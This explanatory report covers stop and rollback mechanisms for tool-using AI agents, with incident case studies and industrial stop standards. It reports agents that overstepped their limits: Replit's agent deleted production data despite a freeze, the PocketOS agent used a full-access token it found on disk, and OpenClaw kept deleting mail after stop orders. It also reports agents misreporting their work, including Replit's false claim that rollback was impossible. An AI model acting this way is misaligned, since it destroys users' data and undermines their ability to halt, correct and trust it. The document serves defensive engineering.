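# Stop and rollback mechanisms for AI agents that use tools

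## Agents that can change email, files and accounts

Stop and rollback mechanisms let people halt an AI agent and undo what it has already done. An agent here is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from chatbots by this loop. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a model that works out its own way to a goal instead of following a fixed script. People now give such agents access to mailboxes, company files and payment systems, so their mistakes can go beyond a chatbot's wrong answers and, for example, empty a mailbox.

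An assistant for the owner of a small firm might tidy the owner's inbox, edit files in a folder that the whole staff shares, and manage the firm's account with a billing service, where it can change subscriptions, issue refunds and pay suppliers. Products already do this kind of work. Anthropic describes Claude processing the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo and files the expense in the company's system. When the system flags a hotel charge, Claude asks whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

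### One pass through the loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, turns that text into action. Anthropic uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, whereas *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses it for everything a multi-step agent needs between the person and the model's provider, including the code that runs the agent's loop. The wider sense is more useful for stopping an agent, because ending the loop requires access to the code that runs it.

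Suppose the owner asks the office assistant to clear out old newsletters but to delete nothing until the owner confirms. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request for one outside action, such as archiving message 4,117. Joshi calls this reply "a request, not a decision". The harness checks the call against its permission rules and may ask the owner to approve it. If the call passes, the harness sends it to the mail service with a credential, which is a key, token or login that lets the agent act there. The mail service checks the call against the credential's scope, the set of actions and resources the credential permits, but doesn't assess whether archiving the message is wise. It then archives the message and returns a result. The harness adds the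 result to the conversation, and the model proposes the next call.

Joshi defines a step as one model request and the tool runs that follow it, and a turn as everything from the person's message until the harness returns control. In Joshi's own desktop harness, a turn can run to about 100 steps before a limit ends it.

The change to the mailbox happens at the mail service, outside both the model and the harness. The model receives confirmation only after the message has moved, and the owner may find out later still. Long turns make this more serious because small error rates compound, as Liu (2026) shows in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, a run of *n* steps is free of error with probability 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. Real errors cluster, and agents catch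 some of their own, so these figures are more an illustration than a prediction. Still, owners should expect to want to interrupt long jobs.

The harness also affects how well the same model works. Liu cites a benchmark of long tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 56.8% in OpenAI's own Codex. Stopping should also depend on the harness, since much of it happens there, so testing the model alone cannot establish whether a product built on it will stop.

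### Context and what drops out of it

The model works from its context, which contains the owner's messages, its own replies and the results of its tool calls. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, and a thousand newsletters will fill a good part of it. When the context nears this limit, the harness replaces the older conversation with a shorter version, a procedure called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses do this at 90 to 95% of the window, usually by asking the model to write the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information discarded during compaction no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session.

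The owner's condition about deletions is one sentence near the top of a very long conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete email, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until the user said so. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the harness compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted mail in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards.

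Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the user's condition. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the condition. When Wang and colleagues restated the condition in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Those 13 remain a problem because the model deleted mail even though the condition was in its context.

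The agent in that experiment ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model well behind the current best. Some stronger models write better summaries, but not all do. Salle and colleagues had several models rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per compaction, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The losses also accumulate because each summary draws on the one before it. Across the models, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and nearly two after the tenth. The models lost these rules even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

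Salle and colleagues then extracted 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them, losing 6% of the requirements about what to build but 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. They explain that an agent can recover its goal by rereading its own files, while a prohibition is often recorded only in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues report a much lower figure, 17% on average, for constraints they planted themselves. The two figures measure different things, because Wang and colleagues mostly placed a single sentence at the start of a long history on other subjects and used smaller models to summarise it, while the real sessions included many requirements that were central to the work. Even the higher figure offers little assurance to an owner who has told an agent not to touch something. Wang and colleagues found that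 using a separate program to extract such constraints and append them to the summary preserved over 90% of them. This helps the model retain the constraints, but it does not block requests to the mail service that violate them.

A stop order typed into the chat is also more text for the model to read, and Liu describes agents that acknowledge "stop" in words but keep acting.

### Sub-agents and the Model Context Protocol

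An agent can hand parts of its work to other agents, which most products call sub-agents. The office assistant might start one for each year of old mail. Each sub-agent runs its own loop with its own context, and at the end the harness passes its report back to the agent that started it. A sub-agent receives the owner's condition only if someone copies it into the sub-agent's instructions. Liu warns that if a harness doesn't explicitly define which permissions a sub-agent inherits, the sub-agent can end up with more access than its parent, for instance through a tool that has its own broader credential. Anthropic concedes that delegated work is harder for users to follow and steer because it no longer appears as a single thread of actions.

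Many tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside services. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a replacement for writing a new connector for every data source. Anthropic later gave MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. By July 2026, the project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

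Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent. It creates a client for each service, and each client connects to one server, a program that offers tools such as "archive message" or "issue refund". The host enforces consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the information it needs for its task.

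This is good for privacy, but it means that if the owner tells the assistant in the chat to leave the billing account alone, the billing server does not receive that message. It receives only calls, each with a tool name and arguments, so the host has to hold back the ones the owner no longer wants. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has also had no sessions, and each request is independent. Developers asked for this because it makes servers easier to run at scale. However, it also means that nobody can end everything the assistant has under way at the billing service by closing a protocol session.

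### What killing the process leaves open

Suppose an agent's owner notices it deleting client correspondence and wants it to stop. The owner needs to know whether anyone can halt the agent, whether the state it leaves behind is safe, and whether anyone can undo its effects.

The obvious way to stop an agent is to kill the process, which means having the operating system end the program that runs the loop. The harness then sends no more requests to the model and starts no more tool calls, but a call it has already sent can still take effect. For example, a refund that the assistant requested half a second earlier can still go through. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* requires a server reached over the web to treat a broken connection as a cancellation of the request. But the server may have finished the work by then, and it may ignore the cancellation if it cannot cancel the request.

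Other activity may not depend on the agent's process, so it can continue after the process is stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) lists work the agent has delegated to another agent, actions it has scheduled for later and programs it has launched that run independently. For example, if the office assistant set up a filter at the mail service to delete newsletters on arrival, the filter would keep deleting them after the assistant was stopped. Stopping an agent can also trigger new activity, because a program may be set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. *Safe AI Evaluation* therefore recommends keeping a record of everything an agent starts and disabling such triggers before stopping the agent.

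Gentler ways of stopping an agent than a kill can also fail. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested command-line coding agents and found that Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. Google's Gemini CLI could list its background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined six widely used agent frameworks and found none whose controls for pausing, cancelling or timing out a run reliably prevented further effects. So after a kill, the agent's loop has halted, but some of its work may continue.

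The second question is about timing. If the assistant is moving the firm to a cheaper subscription and is killed after cancelling the old plan but before buying the new one, the firm is left with no plan. Or the assistant may have opened the shared folder to anyone with the link so that an accountant can fetch one file. If it is killed before it closes the folder again, the link keeps working. A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a system alone without further harm, and killing the assistant at an arbitrary moment does not guarantee that it reaches one. Makers of industrial machinery face the same problem, and their standards distinguish a stop that cuts power at once from one that first brings the machine under control.

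Killing the agent does not undo its actions. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish the agent's context from the state of the world. The context is data, so a harness can always cut it back to an earlier point, but the world can be only partly restored. Someone can delete a file that the agent created, but can only send a correction after an email has been delivered, and may be unable to recover a payment that has settled. Rollback is any procedure that removes the effects of actions already taken, either by restoration or by compensation. Restoration puts back the exact earlier state from a saved copy or version history. Compensation offsets an effect that nobody can erase, as a refund offsets a charge. Resetting the agent's context does neither, and may make matters worse because the agent loses its memory of the emails it sent and may send them again.

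A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee good answers to the others. An assistant that can only archive mail could keep running for an hour after being told to stop and do little lasting damage, because someone can move every message back. An assistant that pays suppliers could stop within a second but already have sent money to the wrong account.

Interruptibility is the broader property that covers these needs. An international exchange on AI safety that Singapore hosted in May 2026 described it as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. The owner of the small firm might pause the deletions while checking what has gone, redirect the assistant to newsletters alone without losing the morning's work, stop it altogether, or reverse the deletions. Killing the process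 provides only the ability to stop the agent, and does so incompletely.

The condition about tampering applies even when the agent isn't hostile. If the harness keeps its approval rules in a file that the agent can edit, the agent might loosen a rule while fixing an error that the rule caused. Joshi therefore requires that standing permissions stay out of the model's reach. A stop must likewise work through something the agent can't rewrite or remove by summarising, so it can't rely on a sentence in the context.

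## What went wrong in documented incidents

Between July 2025 and October 2026, five incidents drew attention because people blamed an AI agent for destroying data. In three of them, the owner had relied on an instruction in the agent's context to protect the data. Most of the evidence comes from the people who lost the data or from companies whose products were involved, and both have reasons to put the blame elsewhere.

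### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, tested Replit's coding agent, which writes applications from customers' descriptions. Beatrice Nolan's report in Fortune that month draws on posts Lemkin made during the test. His application had a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

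Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, meaning data in the version of an application that people use. The agent's permissions covered the live database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one.

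According to Lemkin, the agent deleted the data during a "code and action freeze", which prohibited any change to the live system. The freeze, imposed before the deletion, was the only attempt to stop the agent. Lemkin learned of the deletion after it was complete.

The freeze seems to have been an instruction that no software enforced. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a constraint that the user sent through the same channel as every other instruction, which left the agent to weigh it against the rest of the task. Masad's response supports this reading. He promised a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without putting their code at risk, which Replit would hardly have needed if it had already offered an enforced freeze.

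The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The agent was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. An owner who trusted this claim might have given up, or kept working and overwritten data that was still recoverable. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

Masad announced that Replit was automatically separating development and production databases and improving its rollback system. The separation is the more important change, because an agent that ignores a freeze still can't delete a database it can't access. Replit and Lemkin agree that the agent deleted production data, but the number of records, the repeated instructions and the exchange about rollback come from Lemkin's account.

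### OpenClaw: stop messages from a phone

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to a Gmail inbox. According to Yue's account, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue had told the agent to seek approval before acting, but it lost that instruction when the harness compacted its context, and it then deleted mail without asking.

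OpenClaw's access to the mailbox therefore allowed deletion all along, and only a sentence in its context kept it from deleting mail. In the *Lost in Context Compaction* experiment, compaction led to the same kind of deletion. This makes Yue's explanation plausible, but only the log of Yue's session could confirm what happened there.

Yue saw the deletions begin and sent repeated stop commands from a phone, but the agent kept going. Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and end the process there. It is unclear from the database entry why the messages failed. The model may have received them and continued anyway, or the harness may have held them until the current run of tool calls finished. The fix depends on the cause, because better model training would not help if the harness delivered the messages too late.

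Reports disagree about how much mail Yue lost. The AI Incident Database records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds, in a summary the OECD labels as AI-generated. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give more than 200 and call the deletion irreversible. Their figure deserves the most weight because they checked each incident against the reports behind it, while the database entry lists a single news article. The agent probably did delete mail, but it is less certain whether Yue could have restored any of it. All three accounts are based on what Yue said in public, and none describes a recovery or a later change to OpenClaw.

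### PocketOS: nine seconds through Railway's API

PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses and kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, used the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* relays Crane's account. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage that turned out to hold the production database.

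Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a token on the user's machine and sent it with a deletion request to Railway's API, which lets programs give Railway commands. The token gave access to everything in the account, the broadest of the four kinds of access Railway offers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues add that PocketOS had obtained the token to manage internet domains. Railway's API checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume at once.

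Crane says the whole event took nine seconds, so nobody had a chance to intervene. Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects, already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, which gave people time to reconsider, but the API deleted immediately.

Crane wrote that the deletion had also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume as the data. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway then recovered the database. According to Abdelwahab, the API call had only made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

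The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Crane was writing before the recovery and could see only what Railway's interface displayed, while Railway's staff had access to copies that customers did not. If only the provider's staff can find a backup, the customer can't recover data from it until the provider acts. The claim that PocketOS got all its data back rests on the word of Railway, which has a commercial interest in it.

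After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well. Customers can undo a deletion during the delay, so somebody would have had two days to notice and reverse the nine-second loss. The delay would not apply if an agent connected to the database and emptied its tables, because that doesn't involve deleting a volume through Railway.

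Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools, and concludes too strongly that an agent using it cannot go rogue. An agent can still misuse a tool it is permitted to use, and the PocketOS agent caused its damage by bypassing the interfaces Railway had designed for agents and using a token it found on disk.

### What an agent's confession is worth

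When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. News reports repeated both statements as admissions.

Neither statement is evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model has no record of its earlier computation, so it bases such an explanation on the conversation, which by then includes the damage and an angry question. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation of that conversation, whatever led to the earlier tool call. Replit's agent was also wrong about rollback, which Lemkin could check. That is a reason to distrust its unverifiable claim that it panicked.

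False reports by agents are common enough to be their own category of failure. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 failures that users had described on Reddit. In 679 of them, about a tenth, the agent had misreported its own actions, for example by claiming a change it had never made.

Ordinary software logs are better evidence than an agent's confession. Railway's record of the request shows which command the agent sent and that the request carried a valid token, but not why the model chose that command. A confession can still suggest what to investigate. If the agent claims it never read the documentation, engineers can replay the task with the documentation in its context and count how often it deletes the volume.

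### Claude Code: 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a live project, which analysed historical data on stock options. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* brought the post to a wider audience. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy the files it needed, then correct and test the copies, leaving the original working environment alone. The agent had finished ten related tasks without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

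*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest description of what followed. The agent found that an existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote another to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted files in the live project.

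The agent had permission to delete files in both the mirror and the live project. It had been instructed to leave the project alone, but its script deleted files there anyway because it did not detect that it had left the mirror. The script's log lists 55,550 deleted files, of which the developer attributes 7,332 to the old mirror and 48,218 to the project.

The script deleted about 540 files a second, which left little chance for anyone to stop it. The agent sent a message telling the developer to stop and read, and admitting that it had broken something, but the script had already finished. Even an alert developer might have failed to stop the deletions, because a harness that checks for a stop order only between tool calls would not have found one until the script ended.

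The script also damaged the folder where the version-control program Git stores the history of the project's files. According to InternetUA, Git's index survived but the saved contents did not, so Git could list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. The developer admitted having no current copy on a remote server. Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and Windows shadow copies (snapshots the operating system can keep), but neither Antipov nor InternetUA reports that the developer got the files back.

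Neither describes a later fix by Anthropic. Claude Code has a sandbox, a setting that restricts which files its commands can touch. But Antipov points out that it does not work on Windows without WSL2, a component that runs Linux inside Windows.

This is the least well confirmed of the agent incidents. Every report goes back to a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The mechanism is plausible, since any deletion script that follows junctions would behave this way.

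### The Challenge Sverige: a backup that did not work

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished cut of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition show, weeks before its premiere on 22 November (relayed in Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The newspaper's unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server, but they did not describe the agent's task, the limits on its access or any attempt to stop it.

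TV4, the channel that had planned to air the show, disputes the role of AI. It first cited a technical breakdown. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later blamed human error and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. Landymore notes that this doesn't rule out that someone was using an AI tool when the files disappeared. Lindqvist also speaks for TV4, not Mastiff, which owned the server.

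The two sides agree about recovery. *Aftonbladet*'s sources saw no hope of getting the files back, and Lindqvist called the failed backup "the big problem". The raw footage survived, so Mastiff must re-edit the season from the beginning, and TV4 has moved the premiere to the following year. Neither side has announced a fix. The incident is fairly good evidence about backups but poor evidence about agents, because a working backup would have saved the season whether a person or an agent deleted the files.

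### What larger collections add

Five incidents that journalists found striking reveal little about which failures are common. Three research groups have worked from larger collections of public reports.

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and press reports. They found 602 candidate events and, after merging duplicates, kept 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record had to have a retrievable source and a supporting verbatim quotation. One curator assigned or settled the labels. A second person reviewed them all but could see the curator's choices, so the registry has no measure of how closely two people would agree if they labeled the events independently.

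A real party suffered harm in 184 of the registry's 487 records, or 38%. This percentage depends mostly on how many research demonstrations and responsibly reported weaknesses the registry contains, because they account for 285 records but only 5 of the harmful ones. It therefore doesn't measure the risk of using an agent.

The same problem affects an apparent link between autonomy and harm. Among records in which a generative system acted, 8% of those about assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of report types across the full registry, the share involving real harm ranged from 34% to 45%, with assistants at 42% and fully autonomous systems at 45%. Autonomy may still matter, but these records can't establish that it does.

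The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. It contains 92 safety failures that no attacker set off, 87 of which did real harm. The reports of the five incidents don't mention an attacker either. In all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security benchmark that Kumar and colleagues examined, the text that a tool returns contains an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete a database while trying to fix a credential.

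The registry contains little information about stopping agents or undoing their actions. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report how safeguards performed, and information about whether anyone could reverse the damage was too sparse to analyse. The registry is also skewed towards people who publish a lot, and it relies on searches in English. One research site supplied more records than any other source. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

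Wang, Zhu and colleagues address control more directly. They took incidents from the database that catalogued Yue's case and from a second public repository, AIAAIC, and kept 695 in which something broke down between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They derived 12 failure modes from these incidents, and an incident can belong to several. Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the modes.

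Users had no easy way to pause, redirect or constrain the agent in 81 incidents. In 60, the failure was visible but people had no useful time to act, and in 54 of those 60 the agent was working largely on its own, as in the PocketOS deletion. Attempts to stop an agent or hand control to a person failed in 42 incidents, including Yue's. In another 42, people had no effective way to repair the damage. In one of these, Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear a project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

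These counts cover much more than agents that use tools, because Wang, Zhu and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include companion chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. They class 453 of the 695 incidents as low in autonomy. Of the 42 failed interventions, 25 involved low-autonomy systems, such as a chatbot that continued making sexual advances after users objected. Only 17 involved a system that was mostly acting on its own.

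The collection's main conclusion is that people's ability to stop an agent and undo its work depends on how the agent is set up, not only on the model. For example, Railway allowed users to undo a deletion made through its dashboard but not the same deletion made through its API, whichever model sent the request. However, the collection doesn't test this conclusion, because it has no cases of the same model doing the same task under different settings.

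The public record that Wang, Zhu and colleagues rely on probably overrepresents severe outcomes, consumer products and events that English-language journalists cover. Their search also missed cases. They checked a random sample of 280 records they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, although none required a new failure mode. They copied the repositories in June 2026, too early to include the lost project files or the lost television season. Both incidents also came too late for the registry.

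Incident databases rarely include everyday failures. Mittal and colleagues looked for them in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to flag posts in which an agent had handled a task in ways its user did not expect, and it flagged 4,367. When compared with human judgement, 95% of the model's labels were right, but it missed about a third of the failures that people identified.

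In the largest of the 23 categories, which accounts for 15% of reported failures, the agent keeps running without making progress. One Cursor user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In another 13% of failures, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 4% it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. Users are therefore more likely to want to stop an agent because it is wasting time and money than because it has deleted something important.

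The posts can't show how often these problems happen, because people choose what to complain about and the communities lean heavily towards coding. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each one written scenarios for five of the categories. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category, and the share who had experienced it was unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit. Of the 17 who rated endless running, 11 had experienced it. The survey is also biased, since 45% of the participants worked in software engineering and 32% in research.

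Participants also rated the failures they considered most serious as the hardest to notice, which is a problem for any stop that depends on a person watching. To prevent a repeat, they most often proposed changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the proposed measures. People who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to change the agent's permissions than people who had experienced one. Better instructions may well reduce everyday annoyances, but they are a poor defence against deletion, since Lemkin, Yue and the developer who used Claude Code had all given instructions that should have prevented it.

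None of the safeguards missing from the five incidents is an instruction to the model:

| Incident | Missing safeguard | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separation of the development agent from the production database, and a freeze that software enforced | The size of the loss and the exchange about rollback come from Lemkin |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | A stop control on the phone that could end the process, and an approval rule outside the context | Reports range from attempted deletion to more than 200 emails lost |
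| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token limited to the task, and a delay before deletions through the API took effect | Crane and Railway differ on the backups, and only Railway vouches for full recovery |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | File permissions limited to the mirror, and a current copy on another machine | Everything comes from one deleted Reddit post |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | A working backup of the finished cut | TV4 disputes that an agent acted independently |

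## Industrial stop categories and safe states applied to agents

Summer Yue stopped OpenClaw by running to a computer and ending the process, much as someone might stop a machine by pulling its plug. Pulling the plug is dangerous for some machines, so engineers decide in advance how each one should stop. They choose among the three stop categories in the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Safety of machinery* (2016), known as IEC 60204-1.

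### Three ways to stop a machine

A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's actuators, the motors and other parts that produce movement. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a machine that cuts the power to its motor when someone opens a safety guard. Nothing brakes the motor, so it coasts to a halt. This is acceptable if the motor can do no harm while it slows down.

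A category 1 stop uses the machine's own power to stop it, then removes the power. Werner and colleagues describe a sugar centrifuge with a drum that weighs tons. If the load becomes unbalanced, the drum could break loose, so the drive has to brake it as fast as possible instead of letting it coast.

A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on. A machinist may need to measure a workpiece partway through a job, and cutting the power would let the machine shift out of position. The motor therefore stays powered and holds still, while a safety circuit checks for movement and cuts the power if the motor moves.

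Categories 1 and 2 rely on a drive that may be faulty. In one version of category 1, the control system signals the motor to brake and cuts the power after a fixed delay. Werner and colleagues warn that nothing checks the braking during that delay, so the motor could run on unbraked or even accelerate. Another version measures the speed as it falls and cuts the power as soon as the braking goes wrong. Werner and colleagues consider this monitoring essential for the centrifuge.

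Cutting the power can also be dangerous, because a motor that holds up a heavy load drops it when the power goes. Such machines need a mechanical brake that power holds open and springs close when the power fails. A motor at rest without power is usually in a safe state, unless it supports a raised load that no brake is holding.

### Rules for emergency stops

The International Organization for Standardization's standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

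Only categories 0 and 1 qualify. Werner and colleagues give this rule, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), an earlier edition of the standard, lists the same two options. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a control fault could restart the machine.

The stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command works in the meantime. Resetting must not restart the machine, only allow a person to restart it with a separate command. ISO also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other safety functions, so a manufacturer can't leave a blade uncovered because the machine has an emergency stop.

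The stop must end hazardous operations without creating new hazards, which may require a fixed shutdown sequence. ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering what the stop will do. The designer has to work out the effects beforehand, so that someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller doesn't have to wonder whether stopping the roller will damage the product.

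These rules carry over well to the office assistant. Its owner should be able to stop it with one action, even when it is running in a mode that skips approvals. The stop should leave logging and backups running. Clearing the stop shouldn't release tool calls that were waiting when it took effect, no matter who clears it. A stop also can't replace narrow permissions. Railway's API deleted PocketOS's volume as soon as it received the request, so no one could have stopped the deletion in time.

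### Category 0 for agents: cut off tools and credentials

Neither standard covers software agents, so the agent categories below are adapted from the machine categories and have no official standing. An agent's counterpart to motor power is its ability to cause effects through tool calls and credentials. The electricity that runs the model matters less, because a model can keep producing text without changing anything if all its tool calls fail, and a script that the agent launched earlier can keep deleting files after the model has shut down.

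*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people interrupt automated systems, draws on the same machine standards. It contrasts an escalator, which people can generally stop at any moment without harm, with systems that need a sequenced shutdown because an abrupt stop may not be safe. The office assistant can resemble either, depending on its task.

In a category 0 stop, the harness immediately blocks all of an agent's tool calls and all its credentials are disabled. Services then reject any request that uses those credentials, including requests from sub-agents and scripts. The agent has no chance to clean up. Getting the stop order to the harness and every service is a separate engineering problem.

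This is the right stop when the agent's next action could do more harm than leaving the task unfinished. In Yue's case, each further call could have deleted more mail, while a half-finished clear-out would have done little damage. It is also right if an attacker may have taken control of the agent, because a slower stop would give them more time.

Even a category 0 stop can't recall a request that a service has already accepted. Khan tested a related problem in agent frameworks by cancelling runs while a tool was working. The tool's only action was to write a log entry, and Khan checked whether the entry appeared after the framework had reported the cancellation. The entry appeared in all five Python frameworks when the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the framework could not interrupt. Three of the five stopped cleanly when the tool used code that Python can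 interrupt. Disabling credentials would block more than these cancel commands do, but it would only affect requests that the service has not yet accepted.

An abrupt cut can also leave gaps in the record of what the agent did. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out AI research, includes runs of 12 to 24 hours, and a crash could leave tool calls without results in the transcript. An action with no recorded result may still have succeeded, so if the office assistant's transcript ends with a refund request, the owner has to check with the billing service whether the customer received the money. Disabling a credential can also disrupt other systems, such as the firm's nightly backup if it uses the same one.

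### Category 1 for agents: complete or abort, then cut off

A category 1 stop ends the current unit of work cleanly before cutting off the agent's access. A unit of work is a small group of calls that belong together, such as copying one message and deleting the original. The harness first blocks any new unit. It then completes or aborts the current one and checks the result with the service. Finally, it records what is finished and what isn't, and disables the credentials.

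This suits tasks where stopping partway through a unit of work would do more harm than letting the agent run for a few more seconds. For example, if the assistant has already cancelled the firm's old subscription, it could buy the new one with one more call.

Letting the agent keep its access is dangerous because something may be wrong with it. Giving an agent 30 seconds to finish before disabling its credentials is like braking the centrifuge with a fixed delay, since the agent could use those 30 seconds to delete more files. A monitored stop would allow only the calls that the current unit still needs, and would switch to category 0 at the first unexpected call or when the time ran out. Ordinary software should control this procedure, because the model may be the part that has failed.

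Completing a unit makes sense only if the unit is small and its effects are wanted. If the unit is "empty the mailbox", completing it causes the loss the owner is trying to prevent. Aborting can also be risky, because undoing a half-finished unit may require the agent to delete something. If the agent has copied a message but not yet deleted the original, leaving both in place is safer than letting it choose which to delete when it may be faulty.

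A category 1 stop must also record the results of checks along with the files, because the latest saved work may not be sound. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has an approved version of a document and then saves an experimental edit, which fails a required check. Continuing from the latest save would build on the failed edit, while starting again would repeat work that had already passed. If the earlier approval still applies, the agent should continue from the approved version.

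### Category 2 for agents: pause with the session alive

A category 2 stop pauses the agent but keeps its session alive, with its context and credentials intact. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, describes a safe pause in which the agent stops making changes and holds or cancels queued operations. It then keeps a checkpoint (a saved copy of its context, its working environment or both), reports that it has paused and waits for explicit confirmation before resuming. An agent that acknowledges the order but keeps working fails the test.

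Pausing is useful when there is no emergency. The owner may want to see which newsletters the assistant has marked for deletion, or to narrow the task, without losing context that a new session would have to rebuild.

The drawback is that the agent can still act if the pause has a gap. Khan found that five of the six frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, another action could take effect during the pause if the agent had requested both at once. Suppose the office assistant requests a refund, which needs the owner's approval, together with an email telling the customer about it, which doesn't. The framework holds the refund but sends the email. The owner may then reject a refund that the firm has already promised to the customer.

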